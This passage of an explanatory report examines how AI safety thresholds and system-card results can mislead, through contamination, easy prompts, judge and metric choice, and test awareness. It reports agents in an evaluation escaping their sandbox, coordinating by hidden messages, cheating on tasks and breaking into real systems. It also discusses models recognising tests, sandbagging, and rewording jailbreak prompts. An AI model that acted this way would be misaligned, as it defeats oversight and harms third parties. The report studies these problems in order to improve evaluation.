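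Zhang and colleagues note that different measures can each have their own limit, but adding them requires converting them to a common unit. Setting separate thresholds still involves value judgements, since choosing 1% for misuse and 0.80 for bias decides how much of each harm to tolerate. But outsiders can dispute those two numbers one at a time, whereas to dispute a pooled score they must first work out how its weights affected the result.

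Separate results are also more useful to the people who rely on them. A hospital may care most about privacy and an employer about bias, and neither can work out the result it needs from an average. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industry, recommends reporting a set of results because two systems with the same total can fail in different ways.

The developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Requiring the model to pass in every category settles that decision without letting a low leak rate make up for a death. The developer can publish each category's result alongside the decision.

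## How a developer or a model can pass without being safer

Separate results for each category are only as good as the tests behind them, and a developer can improve a test result without improving the model. This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to steer the economy.

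A violation rate is a useful indicator as long as whatever lowers it also lowers harm. Better safety training usually lowers both, while dropping the hardest prompts from the test lowers only the rate. Once a release depends on the rate, developers have a reason to lower it in the easiest way. Engineers can make the rate misleading without being dishonest. Fixing every failure a test finds is part of their job, but the test eventually stops finding failures, whether or not the model still has any.

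### Training on the test

A model trained on the test items can pass by recalling the right responses, a problem known as contamination. This often happens by accident because developers train on text from the web, where people post test questions. If a model with a true violation rate of 1.8% has learned safe answers to half the prompts, its measured rate is 0.9%, and it passes a 1% threshold.

Contamination sometimes has little effect on a score. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it found leaked or unintended solutions to one benchmark, blocked them and scored the model again. The score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Without this check, readers wouldn't know that the effect was small.

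Deleting exact copies of test items from the training data is fairly easy, but a reworded copy can teach the model the same answer. The best countermeasure is a test that the people training the model have never seen. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, keep their attack prompts private partly for this reason. A developer that writes its own tests has to separate the team that writes them from the team that trains the model, or at least separate the test prompts from the training prompts. In GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). If the model refuses prompts from both halves equally often, its robustness probably extends beyond the attacks it trained on.

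The same tests are less useful for comparing Astra with older models, because the attackers were told to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the earlier models' scores. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of all possible prompts, independently of each other. If testers keep only the prompts that defeated the old model, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on about 5%, so the new model looks twenty times as safe even though the two are equally safe.

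A model can also pass a test built around a known failure without being safer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

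The ranking was reversed in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, where Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than Sol did. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differed and the institute used a pre-release version of Astra. But they show that a perfect score on one test of staying within limits may not carry over to another. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, which readers need to know to interpret a score of zero.

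### Prompts that are easy to refuse

A test can also be too easy because its prompts are obviously harmful. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that the prompt sets AdvBench and HarmBench both rely heavily on openly malicious wording, which real attackers have good reason to avoid.

One study rewrote requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove overtly harmful wording, aiming to keep the intent and all the relevant details, and tested both versions on ten models. For AdvBench, the average share of requests that produced a harmful and usable answer was 3.86% with the original wording and 87.54% with the new one. For HarmBench, the rewriting raised it from 10.55% to 79.10%. With a threshold of 5%, the average model would pass the original AdvBench, but its rate on the rewritten version would be more than 17 times the threshold.

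A judge model scored the answers, and whether a rewritten request keeps its original meaning is partly a matter of opinion. Golchin and Wetter also work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that free datasets are poor. But the increase is too large to be explained by modest errors in scoring the answers or rewriting the requests.

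Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-copies of one another. At one level of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model that has learned to refuse one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies too, so the 520 prompts are far from independent tests.

A developer can check for this weakness by reporting the violation rate separately for overt and ordinary wording. A model can also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems with and without jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without. Those three may be robust, or they may be reacting to the form of the prompt. Testers can find out by putting harmless requests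 into the same form and counting how many the model refuses.

### Choosing the metric, the judge or the scoring rule

A measured violation rate depends on the model, how testers elicited its answers, what kind of attacker they assumed, how they sampled the prompts and how they scored the results. Kaur points out that changing any of these testing choices changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

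R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, shows how much the metric matters. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that called every record unsafe would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 ≈ 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 models had a lower F1 than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of record, would be only 0.5, the same as guessing.

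The choice of benchmark matters just as much. Wang and colleagues ran 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Higher scores are safer on all three, and each model in the table came first on one of them.

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
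|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Each of these models comes first in at least one column, so its developer could publish only that column and truthfully claim the top result. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, may do well on AgentHarm because it is not capable enough to complete the harmful tasks. The score depends on how much of a task the model completes, not on whether it refuses.

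Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring them gave 71 hours.

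If a developer had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, the model would be below it under one rule and above it under the other two. None of the rules is obviously right, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model can do it. METR itself doesn't regard the figures as robust. When a developer claims that a model is below a threshold, the cautious choice is the highest figure the evidence allows.

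A developer can also pass by choosing a judge model that misses more unsafe answers. If the true violation rate is 1.2% and there are no false alarms, the measured rate is 1.08% with a judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers and 0.84% with one that catches 70%. Only the second result passes a 1% threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises the related concern that the judges in Anthropic's tests came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

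Developers can guard against all these choices by fixing the metric, judge and scoring rule before the test and also publishing the results under the main alternatives. A verdict that holds under all of them is much stronger than one that depends on a single choice.

### Testing until something passes

A false pass becomes likely with far fewer candidates than the 100 in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. If a developer tests ten versions that are all over the threshold, each with an independent 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is:

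1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The developer releases that version and truthfully reports that it passed a test with a 5% error rate. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts, so the 40% is an overestimate if every version faces the same test. But developers usually also change the model after each failure, and if they train it on the prompts it failed, the next test is contaminated.

Correcting for the number of candidates takes little extra data. With ten candidates, dividing the 5% chance of a false pass by ten limits each candidate to 0.5% and keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. Each candidate then needs 528 clean answers in a row, instead of 299, to support the claim that its violation rate is below 1%. With 100 candidates, each needs 757. Getting the developer to count and disclose every candidate it tested is harder. Alternatively, the developer can choose a candidate with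 one set of prompts and run the final test on a fresh set, used only once.

Bias tests are especially easy to pass by testing several versions of a model and keeping one that passes, because equally accurate versions can select different people. Suppose ten versions of a hiring tool all have true selection rates of 36% for one group and 48% for the other, a ratio of 0.75. With 200 applicants per group, each version has about a 29% chance of meeting a 0.80 threshold by luck. If the developer tests each version on different applicants, the chance that at least one passes is about 97%, though any version that passes would still have a ratio of 0.75 in real use.

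Trying several versions is legitimate in itself. If some really are fairer, choosing the fairest helps applicants without reducing accuracy for the employer. Testing the chosen version again on new applicants would show whether its advantage was real.

### Changing the threshold

Developers can also keep the test and change the threshold, as xAI did when it dropped its numerical limits. They often justify such changes by pointing to rivals' behaviour.

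Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version warned that automated hacking could pose serious risks but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. According to Anterola and colleagues, the new version dropped the category without Anthropic ever having set a threshold. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but the policy does not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results. The rewrite also ended a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

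Anthropic argues that safety is "a collective action problem" because the overall risk of catastrophe depends on several developers. If only the most careful one stops, the others carry on and the world may be no safer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar argument based on marginal risk. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

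Anterola and colleagues reply that such reasoning can start a race to the bottom. Suppose two companies each let their models answer at most 1% of dangerous requests, and a third releases an equally capable model that answers 10%. The first two could raise their limits to 9% and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

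Restraint by one developer achieves less when others offer the same capability freely, as the companies rightly argue. A developer can cite this to explain releasing a model that exceeds its old threshold, but it doesn't make the model any safer. A developer that changes a threshold should therefore report the next model's result against both the old and new thresholds. The common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose would go further, because no company could lower it alone.

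### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean that a developer misrepresents a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. To find out which benchmarks make this possible, they collected 26 chat models' scores on a range of ability tests, including maths, common sense and medical questions. They combined these into one ability score per model, using the single weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71% of it). They then compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical.

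| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, with the answer in the text | following the text despite a stereotype | 76.8% |
| BBQ, without the answer in the text | admitting that the text doesn't say | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

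The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks tracked ability more closely than a typical ability test did. On the last two, more capable models tended to do worse.

BBQ, a bias benchmark, contains ambiguous questions and, mainly for comparison, questions whose answers are given in the text. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on the second kind as a safety measure. A developer could raise that score by training a larger model that reads better, without doing anything about bias.

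The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation.

A safety gain can be real even when the benchmark score correlates highly with ability, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But the same increase in ability can make the model more useful to an attacker. Yu and colleagues note that a safety test may reasonably judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2, because GPT-2 couldn't help design a weapon. A developer that cites a rising score on an ability-related benchmark therefore has to check whether the risk of misuse rose too.

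Later work partly supports the warning. Wang and colleagues found that, among models from 2024 and 2025, F1 on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. They also found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off. The trade-off disappeared across 18 models, so a handful of models is too few for a developer to draw conclusions about a benchmark.

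*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety and ability are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would predict, so real safety gains are possible and measurable. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing each safety benchmark's correlation with ability. A disclosure could also compare the new model with others of similar ability, which would help to separate safety gains from gains in ability.

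### When the model recognises the test

In the cases so far, the developer's choices produce the misleading pass. A model can also produce one if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions testing in its written reasoning, or by looking for signs of recognition in its internal activity. They can also show the model transcripts and ask which came from tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used this last method in *EvalDetectBench*, with 12 models and 746 transcripts. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of the three proprietary developers scored highest in its family. This method measures how well a model can recognise tests when asked, but not how often it thinks about testing unprompted.

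Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* and *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, report how often models recognize without prompting that they are being evaluated. The table also includes a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Li and colleagues cite from Anthropic, and one for an experimental OpenAI training run from research published in September 2025.

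| Model | Sign of awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental OpenAI training run | written reasoning | rose from 2% to 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | written reasoning | rose from 20% to 80% during training |
| GPT-5 | awareness of an alignment test | 14% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview | internal activity | about 29% of transcripts |

The tests and methods differ, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. Anthropic's more recent cards suggest that the problem persists. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and said that the model didn't always put this awareness into words. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions "concerning hints", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two measures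 in the card point in opposite directions.

#### What recognition does to a pass

The effect on a pass depends on which prompts the model recognises. Suppose the model on the invented sheet recognised 20.6% of the 1,000 misuse prompts as a test and gave a safe answer to all of those. If recognition has nothing to do with how the model would otherwise have answered, the two unsafe answers came from the other 794 prompts. The violation rate in real use would be:

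0.2% / (1 − 0.206) ≈ 0.25%

The model would still be well below the 1% threshold. At 80% recognition, the same calculation gives 1%, which is exactly on it.

In the worst case, the model would have given an unsafe answer to every prompt it recognised as a test. The true rate could then be as high as 208 in 1,000, or 20.8%. If the model recognised even 1% of the prompts, the test could not show that it meets the 1% threshold. The worst case is unlikely for a model that merely finds some prompts artificial, but more plausible if the most dangerous requests also look most like tests.

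Running more prompts of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Kaur argues that if a model uses one strategy whenever it infers it is being tested, further tests mostly reveal more about that strategy.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences, which could cause a false fail. In a capability test, by contrast, a model that deliberately underperforms could appear to be below a threshold it has crossed.

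#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research first found that GPT-5 deceived less in test settings where it more often mentioned an alignment test. But there was no consistent link within each setting, so Apollo no longer treats the overall pattern as clear evidence that awareness made the model more honest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour.

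Comparisons like these can miss an effect, because a model that doesn't mention testing may still have recognised the test. Experiments that directly change the model's awareness are more informative. In several cited by Li and colleagues, researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. At least some models can therefore act differently under test, but nobody yet knows how often this affects an ordinary safety test.

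Apollo treated this uncertainty as a reason to withhold judgement on Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary testing, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model showed a high level of stated awareness that it was being tested. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes a statement that Apollo didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Such results should be reported this way, because counting them as passes would imply evidence of safety that the tests didn't provide.

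Li and colleagues recommend publishing awareness rates next to safety scores. A developer could also report the violation rate separately for prompts that the model showed no sign of recognizing as tests, build tests from realistic material, and repeat them while suppressing the model's internal signs of awareness. Suppressing these signs requires access to the model's internals, which most outsiders lack, and it helps only if the researchers have found the right signs.

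Goodhart's law also applies to the awareness rate. If a developer sets a threshold for how often a model may mention testing, the easiest way to meet it may be to train a model that mentions testing less. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less often than its predecessor, yet Anthropic's system card reports that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that later versions will recognise tests more often and mention them less.

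## Harm that pre-deployment tests do not reach

Even if a model behaves in a test exactly as it would in use, the test covers only one version of it, in one setup, shortly before release. Harm can happen before the testers finish, after someone changes the model, or when people use it in ways the testers didn't try. It can also build up from millions of answers that are each acceptable.

### Harm before release

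The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a safety evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack with their safeguards reduced. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they exploited an internal service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

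The test itself was partly at fault. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages, because agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't check this. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to try it here.

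The incident led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The test machines had internet access, but the models' instructions stated otherwise, so the models at first took real systems for part of the exercise.

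The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents. It also describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is fair for the open internet connection, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, because it carried on after recognising that the company was real.

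Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so even a threshold of 0.01% would have counted this as a pass.

A release test couldn't have prevented the break-ins by either company's models, because the harm happened while testers were still collecting results. OpenAI's research model would never have had a system card. Both companies had also switched off safeguards to find out what the models could do, so a test of the finished product would have examined a different system. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, it could truthfully have reported that the product passed, and readers would not have learned about the break-ins at the three organisations.

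A threshold can cover this period only if it applies during development, as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking does. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists insufficient controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. California's governor released recommendations that would require independent testing at every stage of training and development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Earlier testing would also need better containment, because in these cases the tests themselves caused the harm.

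### Changes after release

After a model is released, other companies fine-tune it, connect it to new tools and build it into products. A chatbot that could only write text when it passed its tests may later be able to send payments or edit a customer database. An error that would only have produced a wrong answer during testing can then send money to the wrong account.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the break-in, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but a pass measured with that set-up may not hold for a company that runs the same model in its own software. If the set-up had reduced the violation rate on the invented sheet 100-fold, to 0.2%, the rate without it would be 20%.

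How much control the developer keeps depends on where the model runs.

| | On the developer's servers | On another company's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can retrain it | the developer, and customers if it lets them | depends on the agreement | anyone with a copy |
| Who controls the filters | the developer | the host, at least in part | whoever runs the copy |
| Who can detect misuse | the developer | mainly the host | often nobody except the user |
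| Who can switch it off | the developer | the host | whoever runs the copy |

With hosted access, the developer can change the model without telling the companies that build on it, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues point out in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company disclosures. A hospital that tested its chatbot in March may be running a different model in June. With downloaded weights, the hospital can at least keep the version it tested.

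Developers of downloadable models often try to control later use with written rules, but these are weak. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences, which grant such broad rights to modify and share a model that they leave little legal room to restrict its use. Even when a policy is enforceable, the developer often has no practical way to detect or remedy a breach.

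Someone who downloads a modified model may also be unable to tell which earlier tests still apply. Nearly all of the 500 models surveyed had a model card, and 75.2% had some safety information, though this was often only a general warning that the model could produce harmful content. Chae and colleagues add that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other models contributed to theirs, for instance by generating training data. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a model's refusals came from a system that somebody tested carefully. The survey measured documentation, so it doesn't show how often modified models are less safe than the originals.

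### Use outside the test conditions

Many tests send a model one prompt at a time, as version 1.0 of AILuminate does. In a long conversation, an answer can be harmful solely because of what came before it. If a user asks whether to confront the neighbours tonight, "Yes, trust your instincts" is ordinary advice when the problem is loud music, but it could be disastrous when the user has spent three hours describing a growing belief that the neighbours are spying on them. If a judge model is given only the last question and answer, nothing in its input indicates the danger.

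The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. A strict diet plan may help someone whose doctor recommended losing weight and harm someone with an eating disorder, even if both typed the same request. To detect this kind of harm, testers have to specify who is asking and what the model could know about them, then report the vulnerable group's results separately.

Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith told British MPs in October 2026 that the company thinks its deployed models are safe but is "learning a lot as we go" about how people use them, LBC reported in *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

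In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues describe this incident, but they compare incidents with financial filings rather than safety tests, so the case doesn't show that Gemini had passed a test for such behaviour. xAI's Grok 4 is a clearer example of a released model with a published pass. xAI published answer rates near zero for its test requests, but one critic reported that the model still gave nerve-agent instructions. The report doesn't show that anyone used the instructions, but it suggests that the near-zero rate on xAI's requests didn't carry over to a determined user.

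#### Many agents acting together

A group of agents can do things that its members would refuse to do alone. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that it shouldn't cause unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded a refusal. Other agents read the messages and declined to take part. METR, which investigated the incident independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

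Communication also lets one agent's rare success become everyone's. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. Tested alone, it would be well below a 1% threshold. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents finds a way out is:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

That agent can then tell the others. A developer that tests agents one at a time can't assess the group without knowing how many will run at once and whether they can exchange messages. Forbidding communication isn't enough, because these agents communicated even though OpenAI had not enabled it. The company believes they generalised the habit from training in which it let agents collaborate.

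### Harm without a failing answer

Some harm builds up across society even though a judge model could not label any single answer unsafe. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. Each page of search results could have been accurate and useful, but the loss of readers threatened the outlets' income and press freedom. As in the insurance example of compositional privacy harm, this harm can be seen only by looking beyond the individual response.

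Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies disclose such harms to investors. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They then gathered 18,229 filings that 328 of the companies involved made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

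Two AI models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human's. The researchers could compare 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event. For each one, they checked whether a company responsible for the AI system had mentioned the incident's type of risk beforehand, and whether it afterwards either mentioned that type of risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident.

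| Kind of harm | Incidents | Risk not disclosed before or after |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 65 | 100% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 64 | 97% |
| Concentration of power | 40 | 95% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

The study calls the three kinds of harm in the middle rows social system harms. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for only 2% of these 169 incidents, compared with 67% of system failures. The undisclosed share of all incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it has hardly changed, at 99% before 2024 and 96% since.

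Differences in how much companies disclose don't explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 29% of social system harms had prior disclosure by chance, compared with 1% in the actual data.

Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mostly disclose harms that could cost them money. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy breach can complain or sue, but damage to public information rarely gives any one person a claim. This explanation is plausible, but they studied disclosures rather than costs, so they can't confirm it.

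The study examines company filings rather than system cards, so it doesn't measure what safety tests miss. It also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which has more incidents in the databases than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. The matching is lenient, because a general sentence about AI risk can count as disclosure. The databases rely on media coverage, which probably favours dramatic failures over gradual harm, so the 169 incidents may understate how common social system harms are.

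A developer could still apply a threshold to some of these harms, but only once people use the system. For example, a search company could introduce a new algorithm for 5% of users and compare the traffic each group of news outlets receives from them and from other users. It could stop the rollout if any group lost more than 20% of its traffic. This would catch a sudden change like the Turkish one. It would work less well for a slow decline in trust, which has many causes and may take years to appear.

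### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

Defenders of threshold tests can reply that a release test doesn't have to catch everything. Some problems appear only in real use, so a developer can release a model, monitor it, report incidents and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. At the October hearing, OpenAI said it could pause or withhold a dangerous model that it controlled, and Anthropic said it would withdraw one if British security agencies or the AI Security Institute presented convincing evidence, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

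How well this works depends mostly on speed:

harm before withdrawal = harm per day × days until the model is off

If the invented model receives 50 million dangerous requests a year and answers 0.2% of them, it gives about 274 unsafe answers a day. A developer that takes 90 days to notice and act will allow almost 25,000 unsafe answers, while one that takes two days will allow about 550. The reply is therefore strong for frequent, modest harms such as fraud, but weak for an attack that could kill thousands, because the developer may not discover the problem until the attack happens.

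#### Noticing and reporting

The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers can be slow to detect harm. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but the company found it only in late July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed, and the evaluations resumed.

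OpenAI says its current monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the monitoring may perform worse on the next one. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This kind of threshold is useful because the company sets the response before anyone has a reason to explain the problem away.

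One company's monitoring helps others only if the company reports what it finds. Companies disclosed just 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their SEC filings. They may have told regulators about more, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The UK has no mandatory reporting, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists as another gap. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants some legal duties, starting with incident reporting, and that Anthropic also supports binding rules. Google DeepMind and Meta didn't endorse binding rules. OpenAI told the same MPs that it couldn't assure them about rogue AI, according to Constantin's *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026).

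#### Who can switch a model off

A company can withdraw a model from its own servers at any time, although it will lose revenue and its customers may need a replacement. Constantin's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describes one attempt to make withdrawal faster. Both companies qualified their promises to British MPs by saying that their ability to switch off a model depends on who provides it. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon acknowledged that the company doesn't always control models that others host. For those, the developer needs the host's cooperation or a contract that lets it demand a shutdown.

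Governments differ in what they can order. The director of the UK's AI Security Institute told MPs that the institute doesn't certify models and can't stop a release it considers dangerous, Infobae reports. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that in September the British government rejected calls for an AI "kill switch". The EU has been able to order a model off its market since August, according to Constantin. California's recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified procedures for doing so.

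Such an order can bind a developer or hosting company within the government's reach, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Pre-release testing is therefore the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation.

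## What the disclosure must show and who can check it

When a developer reports a violation rate of 0.2% against a threshold of 1%, readers can't tell from those two numbers whether the test was thorough or nearly worthless. To judge that, an outsider needs enough information to reconstruct how the developer reached its result, and most disclosures don't contain enough. Some of that information is too dangerous or too private to publish, so somebody may have to check it on the public's behalf.

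### What a reader needs

To rebuild the misuse row on the invented sheet, a reader needs to know when the developer set the threshold, how many prompts it used, which version of the model it tested and whether the safeguards were on. The reader also needs the elicitation methods, the judge model's error rates, the statistical uncertainty and a list of relevant tests that the developer didn't run. If the disclosure omits any of these, readers can miss a false pass.

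*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard with 28 criteria, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed from a similar list after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, but most of its criteria would also suit other tests.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, require researchers to list every claim they make that an advanced model is safe enough. For each claim, researchers would state its scope, the material needed to check it and how much of that material they will share.

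| What a reader needs | STREAM | Proposal for NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and its date | results that would show or rule out a dangerous capability, and whether the developer registered its criteria in advance | the threshold and the reason for it, but no date |
| Number of prompts | yes | the prompts themselves, if safe to publish |
| Model version | yes | yes |
| Safeguards on or off | yes | not specifically |
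| Elicitation | yes, in detail | as a source of uncertainty |
| Judge accuracy | whether the developer compared the judge with people or other judges | the scoring rules |
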